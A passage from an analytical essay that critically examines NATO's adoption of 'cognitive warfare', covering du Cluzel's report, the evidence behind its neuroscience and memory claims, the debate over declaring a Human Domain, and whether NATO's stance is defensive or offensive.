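The newer methods are more precise, but they work on far fewer subjects. DeFranco and colleagues cite an experiment in which rhesus monkeys with a human gene for brain development reacted faster and had better short-term memory, and another in which researchers altered genes in the brains of adult mice. In 2023 scientists at the University of Texas at Austin used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that volunteers were hearing, after each volunteer had spent about 16 hours in the scanner. A decoder trained on other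 people's brains did little better than chance, and volunteers could stop their own decoder from working by thinking about something else. All of these experiments depend on subjects whom researchers can keep in a laboratory, and none resembles a way to change what a foreign public thinks.

Giordano now accepts much of this. In *Cognitive Warfare and the Brain-as-Battlespace*, Giordano and Schmidle (2026) write that most current activity is indirect and works through news, social networks and other media. They also concede that researchers have found it hard to generalise from single brains to populations, because no two brains are alike and crowds behave differently from the individuals in them. But they argue that artificial intelligence is removing this obstacle. They say software can combine biological, psychological and social data to find patterns in whole populations, an approach they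 call "population neuroanalytics", and then test messages on simulated societies. They expect a shift "from mass persuasion toward precision influence", and think even an imperfect forecast of behaviour would be a strategic advantage.

That last point is reasonable, but they cite no trial in which brain data made a campaign more effective on a real population, and the large persuasion experiments of recent years found that tailoring messages to individuals adds little. Their proposals to the Pentagon include a programme to develop rigorous ways of measuring cognitive effects, which the field evidently still lacks.

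Bernard Claverie, who founded the Bordeaux school where Le Guyader works and has written for the Innovation Hub, made a stronger claim in a February 2025 interview with Polytechnique Insights. He said older psychological operations relied on sketchy ideas about thinking, so they could control only the information they sent out, but cognitive science has since become exact enough to target thought processes themselves. As examples, he said an attacker might send members of parliament messages about their relatives during a vote, or send photographs of dead children to officers running an operation. Either tactic could work, but both depend less on neuroscience than on having the target's phone number and being willing to be cruel.

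Claverie's example of a direct attack is "Havana syndrome", the unexplained symptoms that staff at the US embassy in Cuba began to report in 2016, though he presents this as a suspicion. In 2023 most US intelligence agencies judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible. By January 2025 two agencies had come to see a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had at least developed a device that could cause such harm. Claverie says that researchers are "still in the early stages of identifying weapons".

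### Is technology changing ordinary brains?

Du Cluzel also argues that everyday technology is weakening people's minds before any enemy attacks them. He writes that society now consists of "cognitive offloaders" and that "no one memorises important information any longer", because people remember only where to find it. He expects brains to be "radically transformed in an extremely short period", which he thinks will probably weaken critical thinking.

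He gives no source for the point about memory, but it closely matches a paper that Betsy Sparrow and two colleagues published in *Science* in 2011. They reported that people remembered less of the information when they expected to have access to it later, but were better at remembering where it was. They also reported that hard trivia questions made people think of the internet. After answering the questions, participants were slower to name the colours of words on a screen when the words had to do with computers.

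The colour-naming result has not held up. A large replication project failed to reproduce it in 2018, and Sparrow objected that its design differed from hers. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, changed the design to meet her objections and tested 117 people in Germany. The data from the 89 he analysed were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. His paper came out in November 2020, the same month as du Cluzel's first version.

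The finding about recall has more support, though it is limited. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, reproduced it in their first experiment, but only when a practice round had shown participants that the computer saved files reliably. This looks like a sensible choice about what to memorise rather than damage. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons and found a moderate average effect. However, their average is not an estimate of how much memory people have lost, because it pools memory tests with measures such as brain activity and people's confidence in their own minds. For two of their five types of study, they also could not rule out an effect of zero.

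Other research is mixed and does not support a claim as absolute as "no one". Three years before du Cluzel's report, the review *Smartphones and Cognition* (2017) called the evidence for effects of mobile devices on memory "limited". *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (2025) confirms that people remember an item less well after storing it elsewhere, but calls the benefits of storing it "unequivocal". According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), reminders can cut memory errors in experiments to a tenth or less.

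Some evidence even points in the opposite direction. A meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin, summarised in the journal column *Pandora's box* (2025), pooled studies of 411,430 adults over 50 and found less cognitive impairment among those who used digital technology. The studies were observational, so people with healthier minds may use more technology, although the result held after adjustments for health, education and income. AI could still have a different effect. *Outsourcing cognition* (2025) separates tools that assist thinking from tools that replace it, and warns that the second kind can leave people passive.

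Du Cluzel mentions benefits, such as faster decisions among expert video gamers, and admits that the effects of technology on the brain are "still difficult to predict". That admission is hard to reconcile with the claim of a radical transformation. If people do rely more on stored information, an attacker could gain by corrupting it, but du Cluzel assigns attacks on information to the older kind of warfare.

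### Exaggeration and its costs

Neuroscience can make a weak argument sound stronger. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings and added irrelevant facts about the brain to some of them. Non-experts found the bad explanations more satisfying with the brain facts than without them, but experts did not.

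There are many chances to make this mistake in the literature on cognitive warfare. Giordano and Schmidle correctly write that "threat-related information engages defensive circuitry", but propagandists have always known that alarming news frightens people, and knowing the name of the circuit does not help them write more effective leaflets.

Pierrick Devidal, a policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reviewed the field in February 2026. He found no agreed definition of cognitive warfare and wrote that it is "difficult to point to real-life examples with certainty". He accepts that military commentators who say such attacks are already under way may be exaggerating for strategic purposes. Still, he thinks it is now possible to "hack" the brain with devices or drugs. His example is earphones that detect when the wearer is tired or excited, so that somebody can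 manipulate the wearer at that moment, though he presents this as a possibility and reports no case of it. He finds it hard to ignore the money and effort that armed forces are putting into the field.

Devidal shares Giordano's fear of a race. But while Giordano and Schmidle want the United States to stay ahead of its competitors, Devidal thinks that insisting on a response to every advance by an adversary drives the race and wears down ethical limits. He worries about soldiers whose commanders alter their aggression or empathy, because those soldiers may be unable to give real consent and yet remain responsible for what they do to civilians.

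Devidal also objects to describing the mind as a new battlefield, because every civilian then begins to look like a target. He says cognitive warfare is "not a new domain of warfare" and that existing law applies to it. An army may deceive its enemy, but it must follow the rules that protect civilians. Human rights law also protects freedom of thought, in peace and in war.

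## How the report reached NATO, and why NATO did not declare a sixth domain

Du Cluzel wrote his report partly to advise the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation (SACT) on whether NATO should treat the human mind as a domain of operations, and he argued that it should. NATO took up cognitive warfare within a year, but it still has five domains.

### From the Innovation Hub to the rest of the alliance

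The SACT at the time, the French general André Lanata, certainly knew about the study. In a preface written in 2021 for *The Future of Cognitive Dominance*, a volume edited by Claverie, du Cluzel and two colleagues (2022), he said that his command had recently worked on the study and that it dealt with the military use of NBIC technologies. He did not mention a sixth domain there.

The volume came out of a symposium in Bordeaux on 21 June 2021, which the organisers called NATO's first scientific meeting on cognitive warfare. The Innovation Hub ran it with the engineering school that Claverie founded. Du Cluzel was one of four organisers, had ten minutes for a keynote on NATO's perspectives, and moderated a panel on threats and how industry might respond. He also wrote a chapter of the volume with Claverie. The Science and Technology Organization (STO), NATO's body for shared defence research,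 published the papers in French in October 2021 and in English in March 2022. The STO is separate from Allied Command Transformation (ACT), so the idea had now reached an audience outside the command that had paid for it.

Du Cluzel gave another keynote, "Cognitive Warfare, a Battle for the Brain", at the STO's symposium HFM-334. On 5 October 2021 he spoke to the NATO Association of Canada, a private group that promotes the alliance. He called cognitive warfare "one of the hottest topics for NATO", according to *NATO's Plans to Hack Your Brain* (Norton, 2021).

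Three days later ACT announced a contest on the subject in *NATO Innovation Challenge Fall 2021* (2021). The contest, which the Hub ran with Canada's special forces and a Canadian defence innovation programme, drew more than 130 proposals from 13 countries. ACT named Veriphix the winner in *Team Veriphix Inc Announced as Winner of the NATO Innovation Challenge* (2021). The American company measures "subconscious motivators" so that brands can move customers towards "ideas, products and beliefs". Such measurements might help to detect manipulation, but they would also be useful to a manipulator.

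In 2022 the STO's board made cognitive warfare a strategic research challenge, with Norway in the lead. A team from ACT and seven member countries listed seven fields that researchers would need, from cognitive neuroscience to the study of culture. By April 2025 the STO counted 20 research activities, involving more than 200 experts from 26 allied and partner countries. Steen Søndergaard, NATO's Chief Scientist, summarised the work for the alliance's leaders in a 2025 research report on cognitive warfare. The report cites du Cluzel twice, once for a definition and once for the proposal of a Human Domain.

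### What came from du Cluzel and what did not

The best evidence of du Cluzel's influence is the wording of later NATO texts. ACT's contest announcement describes a threat that "goes beyond controlling the flow of information", which is how du Cluzel distinguishes cognitive from information warfare. The report by the Chief Scientist, NATO's senior scientific adviser, repeats another of his phrases, apparently without anyone having asked what it meant. It contains "using knowledge for conflicting purposes", with no note. This almost certainly comes from du Cluzel's "way of using knowledge for a conflicting purpose", an odd phrase that was probably translated from French.

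Other work was already under way. Søndergaard writes that the STO set up its 20 activities after the 2022 decision, but his list includes a project on social media that began in 2019 and one on hybrid warfare from 2020. The Hub's command and the Bordeaux school had worked together since 2013, first on "cyberpsychology" and then on the weaponisation of neuroscience. Claverie and du Cluzel date the current American use of "cognitive warfare" to 2017, when the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency used the term in a speech.

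The report's influence is hardest to judge in the Warfighting Capstone Concept of 2021, which sets "cognitive superiority" as one of five priorities for developing NATO's forces. *A Primer On The Functional Trinity Of The Information Environment* quotes NATO's working definition of the term as a "faster, deeper, and broader understanding and more effective decision-making than adversaries". Du Cluzel had put "Cognitive Dominance/Superiority" on a list of terms for ACT to define, so he and the drafters shared some vocabulary. But ACT was already drafting the concept when he began his study in June 2020. If the Hub influenced the drafters, it probably did so through the study it delivered in March 2020 to accompany the concept. Cognitive superiority is mostly about how well NATO's own commanders think, and NATO could pursue it without adding a domain.

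### The Human Domain

Du Cluzel tentatively defined the domain he wanted as a "sphere of interest" in which forces plan and carry out operations against the "cognitive capacities" of individuals or communities. The forces use specific tools, especially digital ones, to influence what people perceive and tamper with their reasoning, and so gain control of their decisions and behaviour.

Du Cluzel rejected the name "cognitive domain" as "too restrictive". He wanted the domain to include everyone in a theatre of operations, from civilians and ethnic groups to their leaders, as well as subjects such as leadership and organisation. Officers would need anthropology, history and psychology to understand it, and he gave Afghanistan as an example of what happens when they lack that understanding. Yet his definition mentions none of this. It covers perception, reasoning and decisions, as one would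 expect of a cognitive domain.

Du Cluzel relied on Cole and Le Guyader for the broader name, writing that they "claimed" a cognitive domain would be too restrictive. The passage, which Le Guyader reprints in his chapter of the Bordeaux volume, is dialogue in which a fictional Professor Béthany explains the idea to a fictional SACT, General Weaver. The professor speaks for Cole and Le Guyader, but du Cluzel presents a character's line as their finding, as he had done with a sentence from Le Guyader's imaginary summit. Le Guyader also writes that ACT requested this second essay "to further develop the idea" of a sixth domain. ACT had therefore asked for an argument in favour of a new domain before du Cluzel told its commander whether to recommend one.

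Du Cluzel wanted a formal declaration for two main reasons. First, it would get the attention of member countries that had not noticed how conflict was changing. Second, it would start military planning. Once NATO had defined the domain in its doctrine, it would have to work out what the domain required in organisation, training, equipment, leadership, personnel, facilities and the ability of national forces to work together. Du Cluzel knew that this would be slow, and he wanted NATO to begin while its opponents' capabilities were "still low". That assessment is surprising, because the report also warns of a rapidly growing arsenal of neuroweapons.

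The argument that declaring a domain would raise awareness now looks weak, because NATO got a contest, a research programme and much discussion without declaring one. The argument that it would help planning is better. Militaries organise their budgets and careers around recognised categories, and often nobody takes responsibility for work that everyone shares. But setting a requirement does not provide the people or money to meet it. Krewson and Clarke (2026), in *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword*, report that NATO's defence planners have already agreed what capabilities the alliance needs for strategic communications, but that its members have not met most of those requirements. Tanna Krewson was the main designer of NATO's current concept for cognitive warfare, and Peter Clarke helped to write NATO's communications doctrine.

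### Le Guyader's six criteria

In his Bordeaux chapter, Le Guyader tried to show that the Human Domain qualified. He looked for NATO's definition of a domain of operations in its fifty or so doctrine documents and could not find one. He therefore borrowed a test from Patrick Allen and Dennis Gilbert of Johns Hopkins University, who had designed it to argue for a different candidate, the "information sphere". In their test:

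- a domain requires unique capabilities;
- no other domain fully encompasses it;
- friendly and opposing forces can both be present in it;
- one side can exert control over it;
- it offers synergy with other domains;
- it offers opportunities for asymmetric action across domains.

Le Guyader says that the Human Domain "clearly addresses" all six, but he does not go through them. He concentrates on the second, which he uses to reject the rival proposal of a cognitive domain. That domain would "probably" fail because it would lie entirely inside the Human Domain. The argument holds only if NATO has already accepted the Human Domain.

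The second criterion also causes trouble for Le Guyader's own candidate, the Human Domain. He calls it the "womb" of all the others and says that the human sciences on which it rests "embrace, encompass all of the five existing domains". If so, land, sea, air, space and cyberspace all lie inside the Human Domain, and by his test none of them is still a domain. He wanted to show how important people are in war, which hardly anybody disputes, but a domain that contains all the others is of little use for dividing up the work.

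### The case against a new domain

In *There Is No Need For A Cognitive Domain*, published by The Defence Horizon Journal, the Swiss officers Patrick Hofstetter and Flurin Jossen treat the list of domains as a model that helps commanders plan. War is too complicated to plan all at once, so planners divide it into parts. The division helps if what happens in each part depends mostly on other things in that part. For example, air and land forces affect each other constantly, but an air planner can still do much of the job without thinking about trenches.

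They accept Allen and Gilbert's six criteria and add a seventh, that a domain must contain many internal actions compared with those that cross into other domains. A cognitive domain clearly meets the last two of the original criteria and may meet the first four, depending on how one reads them, but it fails the seventh. A platoon on land can use surprise to destroy a much larger unit, and a navy can win a campaign by deceiving its enemy about where its ships are. Both are effects on the mind, but the platoon's surprise has far more to do with the rest of the land battle than with the navy's deception. Grouping the two in a cognitive domain would separate each from the people who have to plan it.

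I find this convincing, and it counts even more against the Human Domain, which is broader. Cyberspace, which NATO recognised as a domain in 2016, is consistent with the argument. Although every modern force depends on computer networks, specialists also attack and defend those networks from the inside, so there is plenty of internal action. Hofstetter and Jossen find it hard to imagine an operation that takes place only in people's minds. Du Cluzel had come close to conceding this when he wrote that a cognitive attack may be happening "in any or all of these domains".

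Their other main argument is weaker. They say that war is ultimately physical, because a wrestler in a chokehold passes out however strong his will is. But du Cluzel was worried about a society that never gets as far as a physical fight, which this argument does not address. It does suggest that much of what he feared lies outside the job of a commander planning an operation. If so, a new military domain would be the wrong remedy, even for a serious threat.

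*Cognitive warfare and the use of force*, an article on the Norwegian defence website Stratagem, raises a legal objection to treating the mind as a domain of war. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force and lets a state defend itself against an armed attack. NATO would have to decide when an action in the new domain counts as force, since the answer could permit an armed response. Lawyers faced a similar problem with cyberattacks, and many settled on counting those that directly and intentionally cause serious physical harm, as when the Stuxnet software damaged Iranian centrifuges. That test does not carry over to cognitive warfare, because Russia's influence campaign before the 2016 American election did no physical damage, and if propaganda helps to cause a riot, the harm is indirect.

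The article concludes that NATO should settle this before it considers a new domain. Du Cluzel agreed that the law needed work, but he wanted the declaration quickly and left the legal analysis to "an appropriate body". The threshold matters a great deal, but I doubt that NATO has to settle it first. Calling something a domain does not turn every hostile act in it into an armed attack, and most cyberattacks still fall well short of one.

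### A dimension instead

According to the Chief Scientist's report, NATO does not recognise cognition as a separate domain, and cognitive warfare is instead a "cross-cutting effect dimension". This means that forces can affect how people think from any of the five domains, and planners should take this into account in all of them. Søndergaard does not describe a decision to reject the Human Domain or give reasons for one, and his report carries its own disclaimer that it is not NATO's official position.

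The reasons therefore have to be partly inferred. NATO eventually defined an operational domain in July 2022 as a "specified sphere of capabilities and activities" that forces can apply in the area where they operate. According to its terminology database, there are five. Hofstetter and Jossen point out that changing such definitions takes the agreement of every member, and the members divide up war in different ways. France separates domains from "fields" such as information, Italy has a cognitive dimension, and the US Army has a human one. Agreeing on a dimension was probably much easier, because nobody had to create a new command or give up part of an existing one. Du Cluzel had also already used the word in his report, writing that cognitive warfare adds a "cognitive dimension" to the physical and informational ones.

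Hofstetter and Jossen say that two NATO members, Spain and Poland, already recognise a cognitive domain nationally. The claim about Spain looks sound, as they cite a defence ministry strategy and a Dutch research paper. The claim about Poland looks doubtful, because they cite only a 2018 article about information operations and later omit Poland from their examples of countries with extra domains.

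NATO's own vocabulary is still not entirely consistent. In *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024), ACT wrote about competing in the "cognitive dimension" and then about the risks of artificial intelligence "in the cognitive domain". An article from the NATO Joint Warfare Centre (2024) kept du Cluzel's NBIC label but described attacks "affecting all five domains of warfare". Krewson (2025), in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*, wrote that an attacker can pursue cognitive warfare "through any domain". She also endorsed a call from a NATO communicators' conference to treat the cognitive threat as "a contested domain in its own right".

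NATO has since approved the concept Krewson designed, which defines cognitive warfare as "the fight for cognitive superiority". In September 2026, two months after the date of Le Guyader's fictional declaration, Krewson and Clarke still described a cognitive dimension that "crosses every domain".

### Defence or attack?

Du Cluzel openly argued that NATO should be able to attack. He wrote that "capabilities to harm the cognitive abilities of opponents will be a necessity", and that the alliance must disrupt its adversaries' decisions as well as protect its own. General Eric Autellet, then France's deputy chief of defence, wrote more bluntly in the Bordeaux volume that armed forces should "read" their adversaries' brains and, if necessary, "penetrate" them and make the adversaries do what the forces wanted. Major General Philippe Montocchio of the STO was less sure. He asked in his foreword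 whether NATO could openly adopt disinformation and destabilisation as responses to an attack, but did not answer.

NATO and its members mostly described the work to the public as protection. ACT said the 2021 contest was for tools to "identify, assess and protect against attacks". The Government of Canada's *Defending Canada against cognitive warfare* (2021) said the contest was meant to help commanders recognise a cognitive attack on Western populations and defend against it. But Marie-Pierre Raymond, who helped run the contest for Canada's defence department, told the October panel that it would support "NATO's nascent human domain" and help troops "fight and win in the cognitive domain".

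Both positions appear in the Chief Scientist's report. Søndergaard writes in the foreword that NATO must invest in its ability to "defend against and conduct Cognitive Warfare". Five pages later, the report describes the STO's studies as taking a "purely defensive posture". These statements are compatible, since the foreword is about what NATO should be able to do and the later passage is about a set of research projects. Still, one of the projects is titled "NATO Full Spectrum Cognitive Warfare", and research into how an attack works is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

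ACT's definitions add to the confusion. ACT writes in *Cognitive Warfare Beyond Military Information Support Operations* that cognitive warfare "focuses on attacking and degrading rationality", which would mean that NATO degrades somebody's rationality when it conducts cognitive warfare. ACT also defines it as a contest for advantage, which could mean little more than thinking clearly and telling the truth. Anyone who reads that NATO intends to "conduct" cognitive warfare needs to know which definition applies.

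### How outside critics read it

Norton's article, which first appeared in The Grayzone, a left-wing American website hostile to NATO, presented du Cluzel's study as a plan for attack. Norton was right about the passage on harming opponents' cognition, and right that du Cluzel wanted NATO to "benefit" from its adversaries' weaknesses. But he was wrong about du Cluzel's line that cognitive warfare aims "to harm societies" as well as armed forces. He quoted only part of the sentence and called it a "chilling disclosure" that put whole civilian populations "in NATO's crosshairs". In the original, the line describes the threat, and du Cluzel goes on to say that governments need a coordinated response.

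This mistake is easy to make because du Cluzel uses "cognitive warfare" both for what Russia and China do and for what NATO should learn to do, and he defines the Human Domain without saying who is tampering with whose reasoning. Norton also had reason to be suspicious. He cites a September 2021 Ottawa Citizen report that a Canadian military command had used the pandemic to test propaganda techniques on Canadians.

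In *NATO's Innovation of Mind Control*, a satirical article in Fair Observer, Isackson (2021) defined cognitive warfare as the belief that technology can reduce whole populations to "a state of brainless compliance" like that of the people who hold the belief. He expected NATO to reply that it only wanted to defend itself, and answered that both sides had said the same during the Cold War arms race while competing for the most destructive weapons. That warning is fair, but his charge of fascism is unfair because it reads compulsion into du Cluzel's remark that experts in the human sciences will be "required to cooperate with the military". Du Cluzel, whose English is often awkward, most likely meant that the military would need them.

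Much of the popular discussion came from critics, at least in the United States. Radio Free's *The Human Mind as New Domain of War* (2022) said that no major American news outlet appeared to have covered the study. In Europe, Le Guyader wrote that the general media had taken up the idea of a sixth domain, but one of his two examples was his own article in *Le Monde*, and a speaker at the Bordeaux symposium had co-written the other. A Canadian communist party titled its page on the subject *NATO's New Domain of Cognitive Warfare*, though NATO had not declared one.

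Krewson and Clarke give the fullest answer to the critics. They want NATO to go beyond defense with "persistent narrative offense", in which the alliance keeps putting true information into its adversaries' societies under its own name instead of waiting to rebut their stories. Civilian institutions in each country would protect the public at home, and NATO's military would act only abroad. It could deceive enemy forces in the field, but never its own citizens or the press. This is very different from penetrating people's brains, though it is their proposal and not NATO policy.

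It also addresses part of Norton's fear, since it would keep the military from policing what citizens believe. The weak point is political control. Krewson and Clarke want the military to have standing permission to act in peacetime within agreed limits, as NATO jets do when they intercept aircraft over the Baltic without a fresh vote each time. But a cognitive attack is harder to confirm than the presence of an aircraft, and people can disagree for years about whether it took place. They also admit that the evidence for influence operations of any kind is "thin", and that releasing intelligence beforehand did not stop Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They would settle for making an adversary's work harder and more expensive.
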